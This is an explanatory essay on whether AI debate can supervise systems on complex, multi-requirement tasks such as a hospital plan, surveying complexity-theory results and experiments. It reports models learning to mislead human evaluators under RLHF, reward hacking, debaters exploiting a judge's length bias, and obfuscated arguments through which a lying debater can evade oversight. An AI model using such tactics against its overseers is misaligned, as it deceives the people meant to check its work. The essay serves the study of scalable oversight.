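# Can AI debate scale to complex, multi-dimensional tasks?

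## How debate works and what makes a task hard to survey

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) decides which made the better case, and the winner earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the idea in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone would recognise it after watching a capable opponent attack the wrong one.

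Researchers have mostly tried debate on questions with a single right answer, such as a maths problem, a comprehension question about a story, or whether a program passes its tests. A policy plan or a long research project, by contrast, has many requirements, some of which conflict, and reasonable people rank them differently. Whether debate also works on such tasks is an open question.

Debate is one of several methods of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check unaided. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a method in production. But Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point to a similar method in a large training run for mathematical reasoning, where one model criticised a proof and another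 criticised the criticism.

### Why human approval stops being enough

The usual way to train a model on tasks that have no answer key is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. This rewards predicted approval rather than correctness, so if people approve some wrong answers, the model can raise its score by producing more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model learns to score well with the judge without doing the task well.

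Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that models can learn to mislead evaluators under ordinary training conditions. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked paid evaluators to judge whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. After training, evaluators approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, yet the programs were hardly more correct. The evaluators' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In one of the question-answering runs it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to try. Both models were small by today's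 standards and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures transfer poorly to 2026.

Newer studies suggest the problem has not gone away. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a mid-sized OpenAI model on knowledge questions, long documents, reasoning puzzles and deception detection. The majority answer of the human raters was right 49.9% of the time and the model's 68.9%. The people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap, 62.5% for committees of three people and 65.3% for the AI, but it deliberately used safety-related tasks on which models do badly.

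Human checkers may do worse with an AI assistant's help. Shi and colleagues looked at the questions an AI model got wrong, where a human check is most useful. Unaided committees were right on 36.7% of these, compared with 20.6% for committees that saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. Another kind of help, which split the question into parts and filled in most of them, was associated with a similar drop. The study compared groups of ratings and was not a clean experiment on the effect of help, but the pattern is consistent with checkers adopting the assistant's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes left silent defects in its work. They often missed the defects but felt highly confident, having run generic checks that could not have exposed them.

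Training makes this weakness systematic. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A lack of criteria alone does little harm, since people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to explain how. They are less reliable at judging what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future system. When training rewards the work people approve of, it removes the errors they can see and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch.

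### One debate, step by step

Debate is meant to make the signal more reliable by giving each debater a reason to find the other's errors. In the version proposed by Irving and colleagues, two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, having been told to choose, for example, "the agent who said the most useful true thing". One side's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so neither debater benefits from letting the other's false statements pass.

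"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards him. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because they see no further statement that would change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

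This debate leaves out a lot, including how the beaches compare and what Alaska is like in summer. The full case for a destination is a large tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and the debaters follow a single path through it. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path only if each debater steers towards the opponent's weakest point. Similarly, an amateur at the board game Go can tell which of two professionals is probably stronger by watching one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

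Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as a claim to test in each setting. Complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to solve and to check, supports the claim for an idealised judge and debaters of unlimited ability. The claim fails when a debater can build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate.

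The verdict then becomes a training signal. In self-play, one model plays both sides, and as it gets better at attacking answers, it needs better answers to defend. People cannot read every debate, so another model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, the debates can stop, and users can take the model's opening answer to their question.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths. The model first writes a solution as proposer, then attacks one as critic. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, acts as judge. It reads the solution and the criticism and votes eight times on whether the proposer should win. Each side's reward is its share of the votes, so if the proposer wins six of the eight, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers know the right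 answers but keep them out of training, so they can measure reward hacking directly as a growing mismatch between the judge's votes and the truth. In the comparison run without a critic, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

Adding a critic does not remove the incentive to fool the judge, because the critic has the same incentive. In early runs, the critic's replies grew longer and it won almost every debate because the judge favored length. The team had to cap criticisms at 150 words.

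Debate rules differ between studies, which matters when comparing results. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose what to argue and allow them to agree. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns each debater one of two opposing statements, has them argue for three rounds and does not let them concede. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic decides for itself whether the proposer is right, and both can win.

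### What debate has to beat

Researchers test whether an opponent adds anything by comparing debate with a setup that has none. They usually use consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time to imitate a worst case of human feedback, in which the rater cannot tell right from wrong. They concede that this makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. In open consultancy, a fairer version, the AI chooses which answer to defend. In this version, their judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. Letting the judge answer without AI help is a tougher test still.

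Elasky and colleagues found in their transcripts that a one-sided defence makes the judge more likely to agree with the proposer, whether or not the answer is right, so the extra mistakes are mostly endorsements of wrong answers. In training, endorsing a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one, because it rewards flawed reasoning rather than only withholding a reward. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also occurs outside the laboratory, since a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the position of its judge.

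### A plan with twelve requirements

A single fact, such as a missing passport, can settle a question about a holiday, but few real decisions depend on only one fact. Suppose an AI system drafts a plan for a regional hospital service, and a health board has to accept it or send it back. The board assesses the plan on twelve dimensions: cost, waiting times, patient safety, staffing, access for remote towns, legality, fairness between districts, readiness for emergencies, ambulance transport, building work, staff training and public support. The AI has read every patient record and budget line in the region, while the board members have other jobs and only a few weeks to assess the plan.

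The most obvious difficulty is the number of dimensions. Twelve chapters take a long time to read, but a board can read them one at a time or hire twelve specialists. Debate also seems well suited to this, since a critic can point to the one chapter that fails. But the list of dimensions may be incomplete. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent carrying out a social-science study, where many choices have several defensible answers and some requirements go unstated. Nobody thinks to write down that the agent must not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then report the most surprising one.

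Interaction, where meeting one requirement changes what counts as good on another, is a different difficulty that adding specialists does not remove. The hospital plan might open clinics in outlying towns to improve access and put all the scanners in the central hospital to shorten waiting times. Each chapter passes on its own, but a patient at an outlying clinic who needs a same-day scan cannot get one. Twelve dimensions make 66 pairs, and any pair may contain a hidden fault like this.

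They also form 220 triples, and a triple can conflict even when every pair within it is compatible. For example, the central hospital might have 40 beds to allocate. Patient safety calls for 20 isolation beds, the waiting-time target requires 15 beds for planned operations, and emergency readiness requires 15 in reserve. Any two of these requirements fit, but all three together need 50 beds. At ten minutes each, checking every pair would take 11 hours and checking every triple almost 37 more, assuming the reader knows what to look for.

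Software engineering is one of the few fields where researchers have counted how often faults depend on combinations of conditions. The US standards institute NIST found that many software failures appear only when more than two conditions hold at once. In figures for a web server from Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), a single value triggered about 40% of the failures and a pair of interacting values triggered another 30%. Three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. If plans fail in the same way, a patient search through pairs and triples could find most of their faults. But a hospital plan may well have more complex interactions than a web server, and the remaining tenth could include the most important faults.

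People are poor at holding many interacting variables in mind. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked participants to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, which requires considering all the variables together. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland (2005). They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. The experiment measured what one person can grasp from a graph, and a committee with more time and written notes could work out more. But the judge in a debate is often one person with a transcript.

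Some interactions are hard to find but easy to judge. The bed shortage is hard to notice in a long plan, but a critic that has found it can report it in one sentence, and the judge needs only to add three numbers, so debate should work well there. Other interactions are still hard to judge after someone points them out, because their size depends on uncertain estimates in several chapters, and those estimates may share a mistake. Irving and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2018. A debater can summarise many considerations and let the opponent challenge any one of them, which works when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they did not know whether it works in general.

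The last difficulty, weighing one value against another, would remain even if both debaters agreed on every fact. Suppose one version of the plan keeps a small town's emergency department open, and another closes it and spends the money on shortening the queue for hip operations. Both debaters accept the same figures for extra travel and for weeks saved. More evidence can't show which version is better, because that depends on how much a minute in an ambulance weighs against a week in pain. The judge can still name a winner, but the verdict will reflect the judge's own priorities unless the board has already adopted a trade-off rule for such cases. Researchers differ on whether debate should attempt these questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues list value judgements and trade-offs among the tasks for which methods like debate are most needed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*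 (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, excludes such questions.

### A correct verdict and an aligned system

A judge who picks the right winner has judged one answer correctly, but an aligned system's goals and conduct must fit what people want from it even when no judge is looking. Buhl and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can fail to be aligned. The reward may not match the developer's intentions, which is the problem debate addresses, or the system may learn a goal that agrees with the reward in training but departs from it in new circumstances. Besides accurate judges, their argument from debate to safety therefore requires that the system has become good at debate, that good play implies honesty in most cases, that the honesty lasts after release, and that the setting tolerates the errors that remain.

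Julian Michael, a debate researcher, argues in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that honesty is not enough to let people simply ask an AI what the right thing to do is, because nobody knows how to reward correct answers to that question. What people ask for can differ from what they want, which can differ from what they would want after reflection, and different people want different things. For example, a health board that asks for shorter queues may get a plan that shortens them by turning difficult patients away. Every claim in that plan could survive a debate, because the fault is in the request.

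Researchers draw three conclusions about whether debate can scale to complex tasks. Some, including Li and colleagues, hold that it can, because debaters can split a large claim into smaller ones until they reach a piece that a person can judge. Others hold that it cannot, because the pieces still require hard judgements and correct pieces can combine into a wrong whole, as Bowkis and colleagues worry. A more modest position, which the experiments of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues support, is that debate is worth using in training because it makes a weak judge harder to fool, though without a guarantee.

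## The case that debate can scale by breaking a task into parts

Theorists who think debate can scale start from an asymmetry between the debaters. The proposer has to be right about every part of the plan, while the critic has to find only one fault that the judge can see.

In debating contests between people, contestants lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered, so they have a reason to make many arguments. Irving and colleagues instead want the judge in an AI debate to rule against a debater caught in one misleading claim, even if the rest of the speech was convincing. They warn that people may find this rule unintuitive and need explicit instruction in it.

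### A game of "there exists" and "for all"

A criticism can be wrong too, so the proposer must be able to answer it, and the critic must be able to reply. Suppose a hospital has two emergency plans, and Alice claims that one of them can handle either a flood or a strike. She names a plan, Bob names an emergency, and Alice names one of two responses. The judge can check only whether that response works in that emergency under that plan.

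| | Flood | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Moving patients works; agency staff don't help | Neither response works |
| Plan 2 | Moving patients works; agency staff don't help | Agency staff work; moving patients doesn't help |

Alice's claim has the form "there exists a plan such that, for all emergencies, there exists a response that works" (∃∀∃). If she opens with Plan 1, Bob picks the strike and she has no response that works. If she opens with Plan 2, she can answer whatever Bob picks. The judge looks at only one of the game's eight possible endings, and would still look at only one if the game had twenty moves of two options each and over a million endings. But if Bob played badly and answered Plan 1 with the flood, the judge would accept a plan that fails in a strike.

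Irving and colleagues use this pattern to compare ways of supervising AI. A judge who answers questions directly can handle P, the problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time (one that grows as a fixed power of the question's length). A judge who checks someone else's answer can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Each further reply adds another "for all" or "there exists". If the number of rounds may grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game with a limit on its length.

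Counting prime numbers shows how debate can split a task into parts. Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The rules make her split her count in two, so she claims four primes up to 8, which is correct, and three from 9 to 16, where there are two. Bob challenges the second count. She splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again challenges the second count. After two more rounds, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only needs to notice that 15 is 3 times 5. For a range of about a billion numbers, this takes 30 rounds. Bob can always find a false count to challenge because the two halves must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Most plans have no rule this exact for combining their parts.

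The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take it to show that, in principle, a debate-trained system could be limited by its own ability rather than the judge's.

### The first experiment

The 2018 paper also contains a small experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters see an image that the judge cannot see. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing single pixels, which they cannot falsify, and the judge picks the digit that fits the revealed pixels better. The judge is a small neural network that the researchers trained beforehand on randomly chosen pixels.

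The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. In these debates, the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

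The successful lies tended to be claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let debaters reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Debate may have the same problem with any plan that is flawed because it leaves something out, if the rules don't let the critic point to what is missing.

The test was favourable because the debaters were untrained search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge on every one. The experiment therefore shows that honesty has an advantage when both sides know exactly how the judge will react, which a model in training has to learn.

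### Human judgement as a black box

A judge in the PSPACE argument follows a known procedure, but no one can write down the procedure a person uses to decide that a contract clause is fair. Later theorists therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers any question but whose workings nobody can inspect. An oracle can also represent search results or sensor readings. Theorists can then measure how much supervision a debate needs by counting how many times the judge has to consult the oracle.

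The oracle is also why these theorists want two debaters. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single powerful but untrustworthy machine can convince a weak checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this result needs the whole computation in precise mathematical form and fails once the computation can consult a black box. The debate result still holds when the computation can consult one.

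### Debaters with realistic computing power

In the 2018 model, the honest debater might need an astronomical amount of computation to win. Real AI systems have limited computation, so a dishonest debater with the same limits might have the advantage. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocols are "doubly efficient" because they limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

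Their main tool is cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced to debate in 2020. The debaters and the judge may question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate, so a liar has to keep its story consistent without knowing what its other copies have said. With a language model this is easy to arrange, by deleting the earlier messages before asking the question. The protocol then has three steps:

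1. Alice writes out her whole working, step by step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that step alone, consulting human judgement if the step calls for it.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. If every step is right, Bob has no error to point to. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the working is. For debates without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a halving game like the one with the primes. Alice states what the computation's state was at its midpoint, and Bob says which half contains the error. The number of human judgements is still constant, but the judge has to read a full description of the computation's state in every round.

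The motivating example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Human raters would see only a few sentences of each contract, no matter how long it is. When the debaters need human judgement during training, they predict what a person would say, so only the judge's own questions take up anyone's time.

People often disagree, so the 2023 paper also treats the oracle as giving each answer with some probability. In one example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out those with clear flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would agree it is flawed. If Bob objects, a panel of raters judges the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

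A dishonest debater can also exploit steps that depend on chance, a problem Irving and colleagues left unsolved in 2018. Alice could choose a convenient but plausible outcome at every uncertain step and reach a conclusion that almost never happens. In the new protocol, each debater supplies a random number at every step, and the two numbers together decide the outcome, so neither debater can control it.

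This version also requires that if the chance of a "yes" to any question put to a human shifts by one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" to the whole task shifts by at most K points. This condition is an early form of the idea of sensitivity. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K. In a chain of reasoning where small shifts accumulate at every step, K can be as large as the number of steps, and then debate no longer reduces the number of human judgements needed.

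The number of ratings does not grow with the task, which is what the proof was meant to show, but it can still be large. With K equal to 1, the published protocol estimates the disputed probability to within one part in 600, and its formula gives about 20 million ratings. A looser tolerance would greatly reduce that number, but the theorem does not show that debates about matters of judgement would need few ratings.

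The theorems cover any task where a person with enough time could check every step of the work. This includes tasks where the AI proposes the plan, as long as it also writes a justification that a person could check in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that these tasks are probably the most important for safety.

The hospital plan with twelve requirements might qualify, but the protocol checks only that Alice followed a procedure correctly. If the procedure includes adding up the beds each chapter needs, Bob can point out an error in that sum. But every step can be correct and the plan can still fail if the procedure only goes through the chapters one at a time. Someone has to think of the interactions between chapters before the debate starts, or the procedure has to include a search for them.

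Some conclusions can't be backed by reasoning that a person could check, even with unlimited patience. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave these cases open, because a dishonest debater could use an obfuscated argument. Later protocols, such as prover-estimator debate, extend the guarantees to claims that split into parts without becoming too sensitive to errors in any one part. Li and colleagues proved in October 2026 that, for such claims, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better than theirs.

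### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by "debate query complexity", the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict every time.

In this argument, the task is a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, gives the address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, the output of that gate and its two inputs. An address among a million gates takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits. With a trillion gates, the judge would read 43 bits.

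They also prove a lower limit on how many bits the judge must read. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each one based on those before, can reach only about half a million positions, so if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most a few bits. For every problem that a debate of reasonable length can decide, the number of bits needed grows only as the logarithm of the question's size.

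"Efficient" here describes only how much the judge reads. Alice's transcript can be as long as the whole computation, and both debaters again have unlimited computing power. The judge applies a fixed, known rule, with no human opinion involved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list realistic debaters and questions about human values as open problems for this measure. Most of the 23 bits only identify where the judge should look. A board assessing a hospital plan would spend most of its effort deciding whether the step there is right, and a count of bits does not measure how hard that is.

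### Replacing the opponent with spot checks

All these results require one debater who is willing and able to argue for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this. They show that a single untrusted system is enough when a computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong. A false result must then rest on many false answers, so random checks are likely to find one. For example, if a result can survive errors in 5% of the answers, a false result needs more than 5% of them to be false, and 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

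Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work this takes by relying on a developer's ability to restore a model to an earlier saved state. The checker asks one question, rewinds the model, and asks another, so the model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. They tested the method with a digit-reading judge like the one from 2018, on computations that called the judge up to 67 million times. The checker needed a median of about 76 calls. The guarantee fails if the model can leave notes somewhere that rewinding does not reset.

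Spot checks do little for a plan that a single bed shortage can ruin, because checking 60 random sentences will almost certainly miss the shortage. Other researchers have proved that no protocol with a single untrusted system can work for every computation that consults a black box, and the hard cases are those that depend on every answer being right. An opponent who knows where to look therefore helps most with fragile plans. The version of doubly-efficient debate where human answers are fixed works however fragile the task is, but Bob has to redo all of Alice's work to be sure of finding the error.

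### What debaters can learn from verdicts

These theorems establish that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training would find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) argues that theorists have largely ignored this second question. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that future AI systems will outdo people mainly through raw computation. They think an AI that seems to solve impossibly hard problems has more likely learned something about the cases that occur in the world, so they want learning at the centre of the theory.

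In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters know a set of rules that includes the judge's, but not which one the judge uses. In each round, the proposer answers a question, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge announces a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the true answer. The researchers count how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

Their first result concerns what each debater should try to minimise. If a critic minimises the number of rounds it could lose in the worst case, every strategy is equally good, because a proposer who is always right will beat any critic. So a critic that agrees with everything counts as optimal. In one of their examples, such a critic has a one in four chance of letting a wrong answer stand forever. The remedy is to count a loss against the critic only when the proposer's case was refutable. In the same example, the expected number of wrong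 answers then falls to at most 1.5, however long the debates go on. The problem with the worst-case objective seems modest for real training, which rewards a critic for the rounds it wins, so a critic that kept agreeing in the example would miss wins it could have had by disagreeing.

The second result compares opposed debaters with cooperating ones. In one constructed case, opposed debaters who follow an optimal strategy give wrong answers in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating models deserves more attention. But their opposed proposer guesses at random on a question even after an earlier verdict has revealed the answer. It counts as optimal only because it would have done just as badly on a different, harder series of questions. A proposer that remembered the verdict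 would be equally optimal by the same standard and would make no further mistakes on that question. So the example shows that this standard allows bad play, but not that opposition causes it.

Some of the case for debate survives this objection. Today's models have been trained on a great deal of human writing and can often predict what a person would say, so they start debate training with a much narrower set of possible judges than the theory allows. Opposed training has also worked on competition-style maths, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that a critic made a weak judge harder to fool. Still, there is no proof that the training will settle on honest play. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that it might go in circles. Both debaters could learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then one of them could start lying again and win for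 a while.

Lechner and colleagues' result on judging errors is harder to dismiss. In ordinary learning from examples, a small share of wrong labels leads in the long run to a similarly small share of wrong answers. Judging errors can do much more damage in learning from debate. In one of their constructions, the right answer is "yes" only if some argument exists that convinces the judge, and the debaters have to search for it. Every failed attempt looks the same as a case where the answer is "no". If the judge errs on the few occasions when the debaters find the argument, the debaters learn nothing from the search. With 40 possible arguments, a judge who is wrong in at most one round in 40 can leave the debaters wrong in about a quarter of rounds.

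That is a worst case, because the errors fall where they do the most harm. But a judge's mistakes on complex work are not random either, and tend to occur where a fault is hard to see. Lechner and colleagues also prove that when debaters cooperate, the expected number of wrong answers is at most proportional to the number of misjudged rounds times a measure of how hard the judge's rule is to learn. Halving the judge's errors would halve this upper limit.

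## The case that complex tasks defeat debate

The proofs in debate's favour assume that a critic can find the faulty step in a wrong argument. In 2019 a team at OpenAI ran debates between people and fixed a series of problems, but it found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can locate. The team included Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the three people who had proposed debate the year before, so the objection comes from researchers who wanted the method to work.

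### Physics puzzles and a dishonest expert

A layperson who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look will encourage lazy and wrong answers. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for rules under which an expert does best by answering correctly. They reasoned that if no such rules work on human experts, it will probably also be hard to train an AI that knows more than its supervisors.

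Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One defended the right answer and stayed honest. The other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any trick. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

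The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. Their first, less demanding plan was to show transcripts to paid online workers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had read a single explanation or nothing. They dropped it partly because debates still failed with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Beating a baseline by a few points would also have been a poor test of the theory, which predicts a systematic advantage for honesty.

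The researchers picked questions on which debate should have worked. They wanted each question to have one right answer and a reason for it that a debater could give. A question about slinky springs caused trouble because videos showed what the spring does, but nobody on the team could explain why. For several other questions, someone found a reasonable case for a second answer.

The early debates, in free text, failed because debaters evaded questions. In one, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The opponent understood the question, but asked what "varying" meant and added a new question to take control of the exchange. Debaters also kept repeating their best points, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. So the team imposed a structure. Each side made two to four short claims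 and objected to the other side's, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed objections. The judge decided the whole debate on the narrow point left at the end.

Wording mattered more as the point in dispute got narrower. Nobody can define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and the dishonest debater would claim to have meant whatever was convenient. Cross-examination, the questioning of separate copies of a debater, helped with this problem. Teams of two people can imitate it by having one member stand in for the copy.

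In another trick, the dishonest debater split the problem up in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they only attacked such a case than when they also presented their own, so the rules required both sides to do both.

The debate structure depended on the judge treating an argument as sound if the opposing debater could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore still win by making an argument too big for either side to understand.

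### A hundred steps and one mistake

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how this happens in practice. Suppose Alice claims that the hospital plan will keep emergency waits below four hours. Her argument has 100 steps about arrivals, staff, beds and discharges, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Only one step is false, but it looks as plausible as the rest, and neither Alice nor Bob knows which it is. Bob is still sure that the conclusion is wrong, because he has seen the records of many similar hospitals.

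The judge has time to examine five of the 100 steps properly. If Bob picks them at random, there is a 5% chance that they include the false one. If the judge initially put the chance of a flaw at 50%, finding no error in those five steps lowers it to about 49%. The halving game that exposed the false count of primes doesn't help, because it takes about seven rounds to get from 100 steps to one, and in each round Bob has to say which half contains the mistake. If he guesses, he reaches the false step in about one in a hundred debates.

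Bob can honestly say only that something in the argument is wrong. Alice replies that if there were a mistake, he would have pointed to it.

Now suppose that all 100 of Alice's steps are true and Bob is lying. He can use the same words. He can even point out that if each step had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 63%. The judge checks five steps, finds no mistake, and is in about the same position as the judge in the first debate.

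So neither obvious rule works. If an argument stands until someone finds the flaw, the liar wins the first debate. If a doubt that identifies no specific flaw is enough to defeat an argument, the liar wins the second and can defeat any other long honest argument the same way.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. The honest debater shows that the number is not prime by running a standard test and proving that the test is reliable. The liar picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which for any X could use the answers to find the factors, and nobody knows how to do that for a number this large.

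Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge. The honest debater can explain that factoring is much harder than checking the test, so an opponent's failure to find a fault in the test is stronger evidence than a failure to find a factor. The honest debater could point to no such difference in the physics arguments, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument like these for every physics question they had studied.

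Researchers looked for features that would distinguish obfuscated arguments, whose mistakes the opposing debater can't find, from honest ones. The liar's steps are not how the liar reached the conclusion, but an honest expert who saw the answer by intuition also has to build a different argument for the judge. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step, but the same is true of some honest ones. The opposing debater might try to persuade the judge that he could not be expected to find the mistake even if there was one. But sometimes he doesn't know whether that is true, and sometimes he knows it only from long experience that he can't convey in a debate.

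A judge who can check all 100 steps of an argument doesn't need a debate, because Alice can write them out and a model that imitates a human checker can go through them. Debate was supposed to work even for arguments far too large to write down. Barnes and Christiano now think this hope was too optimistic. They conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what that debater could verify with its own resources. In terms of complexity theory, debate falls from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose whole proof is short enough to write out and check with the help of some random choices.

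According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI's own reasoning may be quite short, while a version written in steps that a person can judge is too long for the AI to produce. Debaters then have to break the short version down during the debate, which can introduce obfuscation. Prover-estimator debate tries to prevent that obfuscation.

### What extra requirements add

The whole hospital plan has twelve requirements. If each needs an argument of 100 steps, the plan rests on 1,200 steps, not counting the arguments that the requirements are compatible in pairs and in triples. If one of the 1,200 steps is false, five random checks have about a 0.4% chance of finding it. A thirteenth requirement would add another 100 steps, 12 pairs and 66 triples, but the judge would have no more time.

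The danger is greatest when a plan is nearly right but a single mistake can ruin it. If a liar's plan is bad in many places, spot checks would catch it, even if the task has more requirements. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments too large and too fragile for spot checks, though they don't have a count.

A broad plan also depends more on knowledge that doesn't come from step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are two ways to know something, by reasoning through its implications and by learning patterns from data, and say that debate can verify the first. An experienced ward manager may look at a staff rota and know that it will collapse by February without being able to prove it. An AI that has read every patient record in the region may know a great deal in this way. In a debate it would have to turn that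 knowledge into a chain of claims, which might be very long or might support the conclusion less well than the knowledge itself does.

The misleading frameworks from the physics debates are easier to build here too. A plan might measure access by the distance from each home to the nearest clinic. Every distance could be correct and the chapter could still mislead, because many of the patients have no car and the buses don't go to the clinic. Bob has no false step to attack, so he has to persuade the judge that the chapter measures the wrong thing. That is harder to settle for a plan than for a physics puzzle with a single right answer.

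### How far the human evidence goes

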